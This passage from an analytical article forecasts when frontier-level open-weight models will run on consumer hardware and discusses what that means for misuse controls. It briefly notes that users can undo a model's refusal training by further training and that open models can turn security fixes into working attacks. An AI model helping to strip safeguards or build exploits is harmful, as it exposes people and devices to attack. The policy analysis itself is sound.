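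Pateder's assumptions have held up fairly well so far. The four-month lag matches the average Epoch AI measured. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had a shorter lag. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that it reached 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-August, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that Fable 5 had scored 60 in June, though the index changed slightly in between. On private tests, however, *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months, which would delay Pateder's date by four to six months. Pateder assumed no progress in laptops and considered this conservative, but since the memory shortage it looks realistic. Benchmark parity is plausible in 2029, but parity in real use is more likely in 2030.

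Jin's forecast is less extreme than it looks, because Jin counts the PC's main memory. Jin's evidence of progress is a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 that runs the 284B DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 24 tokens a second. At 4.5 bits per weight, that model takes 160 GB, so most of it must sit outside the graphics card's memory. With 150 GB for weights, a 1,000B model has to halve in size less than twice by the end of 2027, so a density doubling time of almost nine months would be enough. The main memory chips in such a PC now cost about $3,000, though. Hesam's Raspberry Pi, which has at most 16 GB, would need density to double about every three months, and would still generate text very slowly.

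The community projection requires a doubling every 5.6 months on a gaming card but only every 9.7 months on a 128 GB laptop, which makes the laptop projection the least demanding of these forecasts. The dates solresol gives for office PCs also leave some room for slower progress, though many companies would have to buy new computers, and they replace them slowly.

jhammant's forecast could come true without meaning much, because old tests barely separate good models. Replacing the tests reopens the gap. Qwen3.8 27B was about 10 points behind Fable 5 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. It scores 20 on a recent release of version 5, according to Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed model already had 58 in October.

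### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the model size needed for every ability shrinks at the same rate, but factual recall doesn't fit that assumption. Li's best estimate was that a year of progress helps recall as much as making a model 28% larger, which is equivalent to doubling its size every 34 months. At that rate, a phone would need about 20 years to recall as much as today's 1,000B model. Li's full range implies anything from about seven years to never. Search or a lookup table could make up for some of the missing recall, but none of the forecasts here gives separate dates for knowledge and reasoning.

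Long contexts leave less memory for a model's weights. One user in the Qwen3.8 discussion calculated that a 200,000-token conversation needs 13 GB of KV cache with Alibaba's 27B model. Setting that much aside on a gaming card leaves 17 GB for weights instead of 24 GB, which adds half a doubling to the improvement needed for a model to fit. A phone can't hold such a cache. The same user estimated 1 GB for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so better model designs could remove most of this problem.

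Speed may be the bigger obstacle for phones. Qwen3.8 27B averages 28.8 minutes per task on the current index at 64 tokens a second, which is roughly 110,000 tokens per task. A future phone model that filled 4 GB and reasoned at the same length would take almost an hour and a half, even at 21 tokens a second, the most that a top Android phone's memory allows. The battery would run out before the task finished if the model got the 67,000 tokens per charge that PrismML measured for 1-bit Bonsai, so few users would care that it matched the larger model's score.

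Even if a phone in 2029 can match today's best model, it will be more than two years behind the frontier, assuming progress continues. If frontier models double in size every year, each year's model takes one doubling time longer to shrink than the last, so the lag grows. Raffel doubts that this will matter for many uses, and suspects that a model good enough for most purposes can be much smaller than current frontier models. A weaker model with the right tools might do as well at fixing a small bug, and finding a taco recipe doesn't require a system that can settle open mathematical conjectures. The formula gives a date when a local model will be good enough for a fixed task, but it can't give one for someone competing with people who use the best model available.

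### What wide access would mean for controls on misuse

A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and close the accounts of people who keep trying. It can also change the model later. None of this works once someone has downloaded the weights. The developer can train a model to refuse, but users can undo that with further training, and the developer can't recall the copies.

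Much of this control ends when a company publishes the weights, even if the model doesn't yet fit on a gaming card. Until it does, most people have to rent large servers to run it, and the owners of those servers can set rules and keep records. solresol expects open-weight models capable of cyberattacks or advanced biological research between April and August 2027, and Mythos-class models on consumer cards in 2028 or 2029. At that point, solresol writes, the technology becomes "impossible to police". A graphics card fits in a suitcase, and people would keep sharing the files even if the main download sites shut down.

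Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Attackers who can pay for servers can already use such a model without waiting for one that fits on a gaming graphics card, so the consumer forecasts mainly estimate when many more people will be able to afford to run one.

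Limits on computing power would also become less effective. An MIT Sloan article on *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* describes export controls on AI chips as a way to restrict who can build the largest models, and reports the researchers' view that this may no longer be enough once smaller models perform like today's biggest ones. They describe a short "governance window" in which large organizations still have an advantage and regulators can develop stronger safety standards. In the simple model, that window lasts 16 to 54 months for a gaming card, starting when a 1,000B model comes out, so a regulator who plans for 54 months could be about three years late.

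Neil Thompson, one of Gundlach's coauthors, describes the same change as a trade-off. If only big models are capable, a few companies or countries dominate, and protecting the weights from theft is crucial because a stolen model costs far less to run than to train. If small models are capable too, both poorer countries and cybercriminals get better tools. In a scenario from the think tank CFG, smaller, cheaper models run locally by 2027, which leads by 2029 either to resilience and broad access or to cyberattacks, lost trust and a public backlash.

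Nobody can withdraw a model from millions of private machines, so protection would have to depend on things like what developers leave out of the training data and how well the targets defend themselves. solresol expects 2028 to be a very bad year for routers and connected household devices built before 2026, and thinks internet providers will have to replace or update their customers' equipment. Defenders can use a newly released closed model to do that work before an equivalent runs on a gaming card.
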